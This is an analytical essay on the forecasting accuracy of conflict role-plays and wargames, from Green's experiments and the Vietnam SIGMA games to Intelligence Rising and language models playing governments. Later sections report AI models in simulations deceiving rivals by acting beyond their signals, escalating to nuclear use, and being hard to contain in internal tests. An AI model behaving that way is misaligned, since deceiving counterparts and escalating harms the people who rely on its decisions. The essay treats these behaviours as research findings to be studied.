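Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts. Some people read a description of a conflict and used their unaided judgement. Game theorists read the same description and could apply any theory they liked. Other people, mostly university students, acted the conflict out. In the role-plays that Green ran himself, which covered two of the conflicts, each player read one role sheet, put on a name badge and met the other parties in character, usually for an hour or less. The group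 then picked the option that matched its decision from a list of three to six, which was the same for all three methods.

Averaged across Green's six conflicts, the role-plays were right 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and the unaided judges 28 percent. Random picks would have been right 27 percent of the time. Green invited 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent 99 forecasts. The unaided judges made 207 forecasts. The 933 role-players produced 158, because each group gave one forecast.

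Commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict before. He dropped one of the original six, about a drug company, because the parties did not interact in it. These are the percentages of correct forecasts for the remaining eight conflicts.

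| Conflict | Chance | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker and supermarkets, over a sales scheme | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Two American telephone companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
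| Managers at British Steel, over buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and a students' association, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and their managers, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-plays beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck once in 256 times. When Green used the most common role-play decision in each conflict as the forecast, it was right in seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists. Most people with an interest in conflict seem to expect the opposite. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 such people to guess how often each method was right, and the median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-plays.

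Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design of the first study had favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. He was not a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues had collected 119 of the 158 role-plays. But he suspected that the game theorists' lead over unaided students was not real, and it disappeared in the larger set of conflicts. The game theorists can fairly object that the experiments tested their quick advice more than the theory itself, since they were unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study and apparently built no formal models.

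*Role Thinking* describes a test of whether people can predict decisions in conflicts as well by considering each party's position as by acting out the roles. Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 second-year university students to think through how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the others 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. Their advantage apparently came from the interaction, because people thinking alone could not work out how several parties would respond to one another.

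Participants in RAND's Day After exercises who advise the president on how Beijing will respond to an American AI programme are doing what the naval students did, and nobody in the room can respond as China. Their advice about American interests may be sound, but these results give little reason to trust their predictions about Chinese behaviour.

The average of 62 percent is quite uncertain because it comes from only eight conflicts, and accuracy ranged from 29 to 90 percent. If the eight were a random sample of all conflicts, the true average could lie between about 45 and 79 percent, but the sample was not random because Green and Armstrong picked well-documented cases.

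### From a pay dispute to an AI race

The lists of options made the task much easier than forecasting AI policy. The researchers compiled most of them after the conflicts had ended, so they could include the real decision. Someone who writes a list in advance may leave out what actually happens, as Schelling's argument about an analyst's blind spots suggests. If a list has a 50 percent chance of including the real outcome, and role-players pick the right option 62 percent of the time when it is listed, they will be right 31 percent of the time, no better than the game theorists.

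An open-ended game doesn't need a list of options, but someone then has to judge whether its outcome matches the real one. This is hard even for simple disputes. Green asked five people to rate how closely the options on his lists matched what had happened, and for three of the eight conflicts, most of them thought no option matched completely.

AI games also string many decisions together. If each of the six turns in Intelligence Rising contained one main decision, and players had a 62 percent chance of getting each right, they would get all six right in about 6 percent of games. The real figure would probably be lower, because after a wrong decision players spend the next turn responding to events that never took place. A game about a single crisis decision is therefore a better candidate for forecasting than a game that covers a decade, though the longer game may produce more ideas.

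The parties to Green's conflicts also understood what they were arguing about. They knew what a steel plant could do, for example. Anyone writing an AI role sheet for 2030 has to guess how powerful the technology will be and who will control it. If that guess is wrong, a group can play its roles perfectly and still reach the wrong result. Precedents seem to help with forecasting ordinary conflicts. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, gives an accuracy of 45 percent for people who worked systematically from similar past cases, compared with one in three for experts who used no formal method. But no past case resembles AI negotiations as closely as one nurses' strike resembles another.

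The dispute over the Euphrates is the closest case to a confrontation between Washington and Beijing. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries were military dictatorships with troops massing on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them together to prevent a war. Nine of the ten student groups reached the same decision as the governments, that Syria would release more water. The students played the countries under invented names and did not need to be Middle East specialists. This somewhat weakens the objection that outsiders cannot stand in for a foreign government, at least when each side's interests are plain. But the outcome was also easy to predict, since half of the unaided novices and three quarters of the game theorists got it right.

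The drug company case that Green dropped from his second study is a better parallel for the decision to release a dangerous AI system. The company's board had to choose a policy on a drug when its own interests conflicted with those of the people taking it. Only 34 percent of unaided judges predicted what the board did, but 76 percent of the 83 groups that played the board made the same choice. Game theorists did even better, at 84 percent, so role-play had no special advantage in this case. The result still gives some reason to take seriously what players do in the role of a chief executive.

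### Do ordinary players decide like officials?

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, called wargaming "inherently a method of research". But Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, wrote that the field's "guild-like communities" had often resisted advances in social science. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argued that political scientists could use wargames to study rare events and subjects on which real evidence is hard to observe. This reasoning also applies to a race to build AGI.

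Their main argument concerns ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they would in the real world. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, lists the four reasons they give for expecting wargames to have greater ecological validity than surveys: players become absorbed in the game, elite players resemble real decision-makers, players interact, and they face the consequences of their own choices. The main AI exercises each lack at least one of these features. RAND's exercises have included officials as players, but the second turn is prepared in advance, so their advice has no effect on it. In Intelligence Rising, players' choices have many consequences, but few of the players have held high office.

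Tecott thinks the argument is promising but incomplete, because a wargame can be more realistic than a survey and still not realistic enough. When the real decision could destroy cities and kill millions, it is a big assumption that players would think as policymakers do under that stress. The result may also depend on the particular events that lead to the crisis in the scenario. Tecott advises researchers to avoid wargames when real data are readily available, which is sensible given what a game costs.

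There is little evidence on whether seniority matters. Two of Green's 22 groups in the nurses' dispute consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, when Green stopped them and asked what they would have decided. Both chose the real outcome, as did 16 of the other 20 groups. In the British Steel case, he gave the leading roles in eight groups to people who described themselves as natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those eight groups were right, as were five of the other nine.

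In *The Ombudsman*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. He concluded in his thesis that expertise did not appear to affect accuracy, but those experts were predicting other people's decisions rather than making their own.

Students may do as well as professionals when a role leaves little room for choice. In an experiment that Green describes, people who knew which side of a lawsuit they would represent read the same papers as their opponents but gave different estimates of a fair judgment. If merely assigning a side can change someone's judgment, a student and a union leader on the same side may well make the same decision. They are less likely to agree when the decision depends on one person's character. For example, a student can probably work out why China wants chips, but not whether a particular president will keep a promise to sell them.

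The experienced negotiators were also slower. If real officials bargain more carefully than students, players in AI games will tend to reach agreements and launch attacks too quickly, even when they eventually make the right choice.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to use games to explain why something happened rather than to predict what will happen. Tecott doubts that the two can be separated, because knowing a cause helps people predict its effect. Tecott is right about comparisons. If groups with reliable inspections cheated less over many games than groups without them, we should expect inspections to reduce cheating in reality too, though perhaps not by the same amount. But we could not infer from those games how often governments will cheat. Similarly, China invaded Taiwan in about a third of recent Intelligence Rising games, but Green's experiments don't support using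 that frequency as the probability of a real invasion.

### The warnings about Vietnam

Green's players chose from a list that included the real decision, and the events were already over. American officials who gamed the Vietnam War in the 1960s had neither advantage. Their SIGMA games, played in the Pentagon, are the best-known case of a political game anticipating a real war, and of a government going ahead with the war despite the game.

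The first game of 1964, SIGMA I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April. It was meant to test America's proposed strategies in an escalating conflict, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). Three teams of about 15 people each came from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. According to the Hoover Institution, one team played the United States and South Vietnam, another played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in the south), and the third played China. Each team made two moves, and the controllers could rule on the results as they saw fit.

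The game suggested that American air power would do little to stop the Viet Cong, who needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day. According to its final report, quoted in War on the Rocks, the proposed policy needed strong backing from Congress and the public. In 1966 the controllers of a later game warned that public opinion might matter more than the American team had assumed. That warning is more impressive than the general one about a long war, because public opinion eventually made the war so hard for Washington to continue.

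A second game followed in the late summer of 1964, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Kempster (1985) described it in the Los Angeles Times article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. In almost all the SIGMA games, the communists won or the war reached a stalemate that led to protests in America.

That record is good, but it does not show that the games produced the insight. The players had read the intelligence reports, and those who already doubted the policy may have brought their doubts with them. Testing whether the games helped would have required asking similar officials for written forecasts without a game, as Green did with his unaided judges. The SIGMA games are also famous because the war went badly, and a game that predicted a quick American victory would be much less likely to have a newspaper article about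 it. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues warn, in Tecott's summary, that decisions about what to record and declassify can also bias the archive.

At a Hoover Institution event, H. R. McMaster, a historian of the Vietnam War and former national security adviser, said that the Johnson administration ignored the games' ominous conclusions. In his view, this set up "some really bad decision making in 1964 and 1965". The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* records that SIGMA II-65 ran from 26 to 30 July 1965, with players ranking from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar standing. On the third day, President Johnson announced that he was raising American troop numbers in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

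War on the Rocks calls the games remarkably influential for many players, including John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, who both wrote about how the games had made them more doubtful. Both men were very senior, but the decision was the president's, and a game can persuade everyone who plays it without influencing a president who did not take part.

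In 1999, the New Zealand government was about to split up the largest rival of Contact Energy, an electricity company. Contact's executives role-played the managers of the new competitors to see how they would behave. According to Green, the result was so far from what the executives believed about the market that they ignored it. They tried game theory instead, which did not help, and one of them later said that the role-play had "already foretold the future". The executives had played the roles themselves, so taking part in a role-play does not ensure that decision-makers will accept its result. Avin and colleagues mention an older finding that readers tend to reject predictions that differ from their own, yet accept the same events once they have happened.

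A game can also influence people without being accurate. In the title of his account of an AI crisis simulation, Steven Adler says the game changed how he thinks about AI risk. This shows that the game was vivid, but one with badly mistaken assumptions would probably be just as vivid to its players.

### Intelligence Rising against the record

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied games that ended in July 2024, so the games can be partly checked against later events. The researchers did not publish forecasts with probabilities, which makes it easy to score the games too generously. A game set to start in 2020, with two-year turns, would be in the fourth of its six turns in December 2026. The most dramatic findings concern the last two turns, which can't be checked yet.

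The simulation designers chose a fast pace of AI progress, and that expectation has held up best, whether through good judgement or luck. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that when the reasoning test of the same name appeared that month, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70 percent with the standard one, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

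However, AI has not clearly reached the end of the game's technology tree. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task drawn from its work. A player would have trouble placing such systems on the tree, because the models can excel at problems most people can't solve and still do ordinary research badly.

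The choice of companies has aged less well. The game included large established firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which began as start-ups, now compete with Google for the lead. Anthropic was founded in 2021, too late to be included in a game designed in 2019 or 2020. The facilitators were right that the cost of computing power would leave a few organisations with most of the influence over AI. But even a game with the right number of powerful companies can mislead if it has the wrong ones. A young company that depends on outside investors and its reputation for safety may respond to a government's threat very differently from Alphabet, which has a huge advertising business to fall back on.

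The American government's real behaviour partly matches its behaviour in the games. In most games it backed its companies instead of restraining them, and tried to take more control only near the end. In reality, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

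Players in the games could use export controls, and they used them against China. A list of options written in 2021 would probably not have included a move like using them to take an American company's product off the market. A game with two-year turns could easily leave it out too, because the models were unavailable for 19 days, or about 48 seconds of play in Intelligence Rising.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, looks more like the partnerships that American teams usually form with their companies. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Players rarely made auditing a priority, so the real government has done more on this point than the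 simulated ones. It also acted late, as simulated governments do, although the facilitators had written that lateness into the simulations' rules.

The games' results on agreements between the United States and China are harder to compare with real events. AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, but players in the games also talked constantly and seldom agreed to slow down, so talks are consistent with the games' pessimistic results. A commitment that limits what laboratories may do, and that each side can verify, would count against those results.

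A fairer test would run the role-plays before the real decisions are made. Green called for more research on unresolved conflicts, and AI policy has many. Under the accord, for example, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Organisers could ask ten groups to play the companies and the White House, have them choose from a list of outcomes fixed in advance, and publish the most common answer before the deadline. Other people could predict the same outcome without role-playing. Eight disputes would be enough for a first result, since someone with a 28 percent chance of guessing each one correctly would get six or more right less than 1 percent of the time.

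### Is anyone holding a model back?

No team in the 43 games refused to deploy radically transformative AI once it was ready. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) seems at first to report the opposite in real life. It reports that both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

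This is at least evidence that competition does not always make companies release a finished model. If real companies were as single-minded as the teams in the games, they would have less reason to withhold a better product from customers while a rival was close behind.

But commercial models may not be comparable to the technology in the game. The final deployment in the game can decide who dominates the world, whereas releasing a better commercial model usually brings more customers and a few months' lead. A company willing to lose those customers might still be unwilling to let a competitor dominate the world.

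A company can also withhold a model from the public and still use it. Staff at the two companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. A laboratory that uses its best model for AI research is still racing, perhaps faster than before, because it can give the model computing power that customers would otherwise use. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In Intelligence Rising, this would count as moving research from public to secret, which the game's teams did all the time.

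Whether the companies' waiting contradicts the facilitators' finding also depends on their reasons. They might be waiting because they fear an accident, because the government has asked them to, or because the model costs too much to run for the public. Only fear of an accident would contradict the finding, and only if the company kept waiting when it believed a rival was about to deploy something equally powerful. Axios reports what employees fear and what the companies say they may do, but this doesn't show what either company would do in that position.

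## Can language models take the place of human players?

Language models can play governments in a wargame, but they do not reliably make the same choices as people. In the most recent comparison with students, the best models picked the same action as the students about half the time in the first round and no more than a third of the time in the second. Models are more promising for studying the effects of rule changes and for finding options that a person can check.

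The attraction is speed. The 43 Intelligence Rising games took nearly four years to accumulate. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, estimate that AI players allow hundreds of runs in a few hours. Organisers could also change one condition and keep everything else the same, which is very hard with people. Military interest is growing too. By October the US Naval War College had hosted its first conference on AI in wargaming, according to Wargaming Weekly (2026), in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*

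### How a simulated game works

Organisers write each model a role prompt in place of a role sheet. A program sends each model a description of the world and collects its actions. An adjudicator, which may also be a model, decides the results, and the program adds them to the next turn's prompt. The organisers get a complete transcript, which usually includes the reasons the models gave.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) presents Snow Globe, an open-source system for games in which players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Language models, people or both can carry out any stage, from writing the scenario to analysing the transcript. One of the system's trial games was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

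When language models serve as both players and adjudicator, similar software decides what the actors try and what happens, a problem that human games have only in a milder form. For example, a model playing China might announce a blockade, and the adjudicating model might write that an American destroyer opened fire, starting a war that neither player chose. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. That seems too strict for brainstorming but reasonable for any result that officials might cite as evidence.

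### Six models and the students' choices

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had played four simulations at American universities. Three were about the Middle East, the Arctic, and tensions among the United States, China and Taiwan. The fourth was about an American wildfire and lasted one round instead of two. Each group of students represented one actor and chose one economic, one security and one political action each round from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

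| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 (%) | Same choice as students, round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

A model that picked at random would agree with the students between 17 and 33 percent of the time, depending on how many options each menu listed. Gemini and Claude clearly beat that rate in the first round, but no model clearly did in the second.

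The prompt's format may explain the drop. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but the published prompt has a model decide both rounds in a single answer. If the models received only this prompt, they had to choose their second actions without knowing the results of the first.

The prompt also has one model decide for every actor in a simulation, so the United States and China are not separate players who must respond to each other. This resembles the experiment in which Green and Armstrong's students thought through each party's position and did little better than guessing. A fairer test of models as players would give each actor its own model and let the models respond to each other.

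Solopova and colleagues do not report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. If they would have agreed 55 percent of the time, Gemini's first-round choices would be about as close to the students' as another student group's. If they would have agreed 90 percent of the time, Gemini would be a poor substitute for students.

Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards sanctions and supply-chain measures, while the students more often chose closer economic alignment with partners. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, and Mistral's choices changed the most. Yet the models mostly justified their actions as ways to preserve stability or cooperate, and rarely in openly adversarial terms, so their explanations make the play seem more peaceful than it was.

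Agreement was highest in the wildfire simulation, lower in the Taiwan simulation and lowest in the Arctic one. AI negotiations are more like the Arctic and Taiwan cases, where governments are rivals, so the overall averages probably overstate how well models can stand in for human players in AI negotiations.

### The first comparisons with experts

The earlier studies used older models but more experienced people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, played a game in which they advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Each model then simulated whole teams in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also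 more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

The simulated team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath had no significant effect on the team's decisions, though one would expect a very large effect with human players.

George Mason University ran a related scenario in December 2023 with two American councils, one made up of people and one in which GPT-4 played every member. A human team played China against each council separately. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that the human council threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down against the human council, but when it played GPT-4 it attacked the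 islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

This is weak evidence about deterrence, because each council played only once, Americans played China, and those players were not fully separated from the human council's meetings. The more useful result is that GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation and public communication that the human council had not considered. Council members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such proposals if someone had made them. Schelling valued games for producing ideas of this kind, and GPT-4 did not have to resemble a real official to supply them.

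### What newer models have changed

By 2026, models in simulations were deceiving each other rather than agreeing to a farcical degree. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling more than 300 turns, with both sides choosing their actions at the same time. According to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, Claude first built trust by doing what it had signalled, then went further than its signals as the conflict grew.

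King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports that no model in its 21 games chose any of the eight de-escalatory options on the menu, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Real governments routinely make small concessions, so these results are a poor guide to how they would bargain.

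A second George Mason game, in November 2025, produced almost the opposite behaviour. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés from NATO countries in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage. The attachés split over whether to keep pressing or show restraint. So a model can put human players under realistic pressure, which would be useful in exercises such as RAND's, where nobody plays China.

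Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that specialists on Russia found this opponent too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or sent a personal message from one leader to another. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which included a penalty for escalation and did not describe Vladimir Putin's personality. The game used ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by then, so the prompt probably also explains much of the model's purposeful play.

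### Why do the models escalate?

The idea that AI players are warlike goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In that study, a model controlled each of eight simulated countries and could choose up to three actions a turn from a list of 27, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. All five models tested escalated in some form, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author, later said "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

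League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same when they had models play two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models avoided war, and did so again when one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

The escalation has at least three possible causes. Payne attributes it to the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who described wargame data as human data in War on the Rocks, blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect the game itself, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's models, theirs began without assigned goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

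They propose separating the effects of these two differences by running one model a few hundred times in one scenario. A quarter of the runs would have both a menu and an assigned goal, a quarter would have neither, and the rest would have only one of the two. If assigned goals cause escalation, it should be higher in the runs with a goal, whether or not they have a menu. If escalation is high in all four groups, the model or its training is the more likely cause, although the scenario could also be responsible.

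The evidence so far somewhat favours the game as the explanation for the models' behaviour. In League and Dawson's third test the models apparently still wrote their own moves, so nuclear use does not seem to require a menu of moves. GPT-5.2 was passive in Payne's games until it faced a deadline, then became ruthless, though the model itself had not changed. This matters for AI policy games because nearly every role sheet assigns goals. A human player told to close the gap in computing power knows that a real government would also want to avoid a war, but a model may need to be told this.

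The second experiment would start from a historical crisis and change the facts step by step to find the point at which a model stops repeating history. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. Similarly, models trained on *AI 2027* or accounts of Intelligence Rising might race in an AI game because they had learned that story. In that case, their agreement with earlier human games would prove very little. The third experiment would repeat the first two with many models.

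### Models in an AI race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a simple game that is the closest match to the competition in Intelligence Rising. Each round, every company chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Safe adds 1 point of progress, while Unsafe adds 1.5 and pays more that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The leading company then wins a prize of 100, but it may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of its choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner that chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 percent maximum has a 40 percent chance of ending with nothing.

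Pham and colleagues compared the behaviour of models in two-player races with that of 341 people from an earlier experiment. They sorted the players into four patterns of behaviour, such as starting cautiously or starting aggressively and then copying the opponent.

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds (%) | Most common pattern | Share with that pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 | Cautious start | 99 |
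| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | Cautious start | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | Cautious start | 67 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 | Cautious start | 52 |
| Humans | 56 | Aggressive start | 50 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73 | Aggressive start | 78 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83 | Aggressive start | 83 |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human average, but nothing predicted its choices well, whereas the opponent's previous move best predicted what people did next. This difference would be crucial in a game about agreements, since a treaty depends on each side responding to what the other does.

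A model can also make plausible moves without working out how they affect the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices ranged from 0 to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same game. Larger models would probably do better, but organisers should run such checks before they interpret any model's strategy.

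### A thousand runs of one player

League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise answer that is still wrong. In the race game, for example, human players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. From 1,000 independent decisions by GPT-5-nano, a researcher would estimate 17 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The same number of decisions by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite would give an estimate of 83 percent, with the same margin.

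Using several models helps, but less than one might hope. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the models' true averages and *r* the standard deviation of single runs around their own model's average. With *m* models and *n* runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

*s*²/*m* + *r*²/(*mn*).

More runs shrink only the second term. Pham and colleagues compared seven models in the two-player race, with an average of about 51 percent and an *s* of about 28 points. Even with unlimited runs, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 77 percent. That calculation treats the seven models as independent, although they come from only three companies. Pham and colleagues use the race as their main unit of analysis, so a nine-round race between two models counts once although it produces 18 decisions.

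The objection therefore rules out using one model to estimate how often governments would race. It is weaker against comparisons between versions of a game, because a bias that is the same in both versions doesn't change the difference between them. In the Taiwan game, Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, the training of its crew and whether China wanted to escalate. Only China's attitude significantly affected the experts' choices, and the same was true of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though these two models matched the experts on fewer than half of the individual actions. GPT-3.5 also reacted to the crew's training.

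Three comparisons are few, and a model's bias can change with the condition. Pham and colleagues found that models differed both in how often they chose Unsafe overall and in how they responded to a higher risk of a setback. A researcher who finds that inspections reduce cheating should check that the effect has the same direction in models from several companies, and then in at least a few games with human players.

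Organisers might try to create variety by giving each run a different character. This failed in 2024 with pacifist and sociopathic characters, but it worked in the newer race game. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race of three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time with the most cautious characters and 63 percent with the boldest. Organisers then have to choose the mix of cautious and bold characters, which may determine the result.

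Human players are not fully independent either, since those in Intelligence Rising came largely from the same networks. But even a fairly narrow group of people varies more than copies of one model. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that a model able to mirror human decisions would still miss how weird people are. The race game supports this. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven types, and people produced all of them, while Claude Opus 5 produced two.

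### From crises to treaties

Few, if any, published simulations seem to have language models negotiate an AI treaty as the United States, China and the European Union. In *NomicLaw* (2025), models propose and vote on rules for four dilemmas in AI governance, but they do not represent countries, and each earns points when its own proposal is accepted. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), models play AI developers, regulators and users. *TradeWar* (2026) covers bargaining between states, but over trade and in an anonymised setting, and it states that it should not be used for prediction.

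We can learn something from military crisis games about the last hours of a negotiation, when a deadline is close and both sides can make threats. GPT-5.2's behaviour is a good reason to test any simulated negotiation with and without a deadline. Claude's failures to act as it had signalled are a reason to compare models' promises with their secret actions, as the defection check in Intelligence Rising does.

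The same games reveal very little about the earlier work of deciding which chips to count, who inspects them and what each side gets in return. Their menu of actions runs from surrender to nuclear war and doesn't include negotiating a clause on inspections. Models that refuse every concession in a nuclear crisis might make the opposite error in a treaty game and sign a draft too readily, given how cooperatively they explained their choices in the students' simulations. Nobody has shown which tendency would be stronger, so the failure rate in crises is not even a rough estimate of the failure rate for treaties.

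A model could also help human players without replacing them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) tests a model as a neutral mediator. Each side tells the mediator its interests in confidence, and the mediator proposes a new deal that takes effect only if both accept. An organiser could add such a mediator to a human treaty game fairly easily, though the person playing China would have good reason to ask which company made the model and in which country.

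Organisers could already use models to look for loopholes. They could give several models the text of the Singapore Agreement and ask each to play a company that wants to continue its research. This might reveal, before anyone signed, that the agreement left out companies that no player represented. A lawyer could confirm the gap by reading the text, so it would not matter whether the model behaved like a real company.

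To use models for more than this, researchers need a treaty game that people have also played. They could compare human groups with and without an inspection system, then repeat the comparison several hundred times with models from different companies. If the models got the direction of the effect right in several such comparisons, organisers could use them to test dozens of rule changes cheaply and run human games only for the most promising ones.
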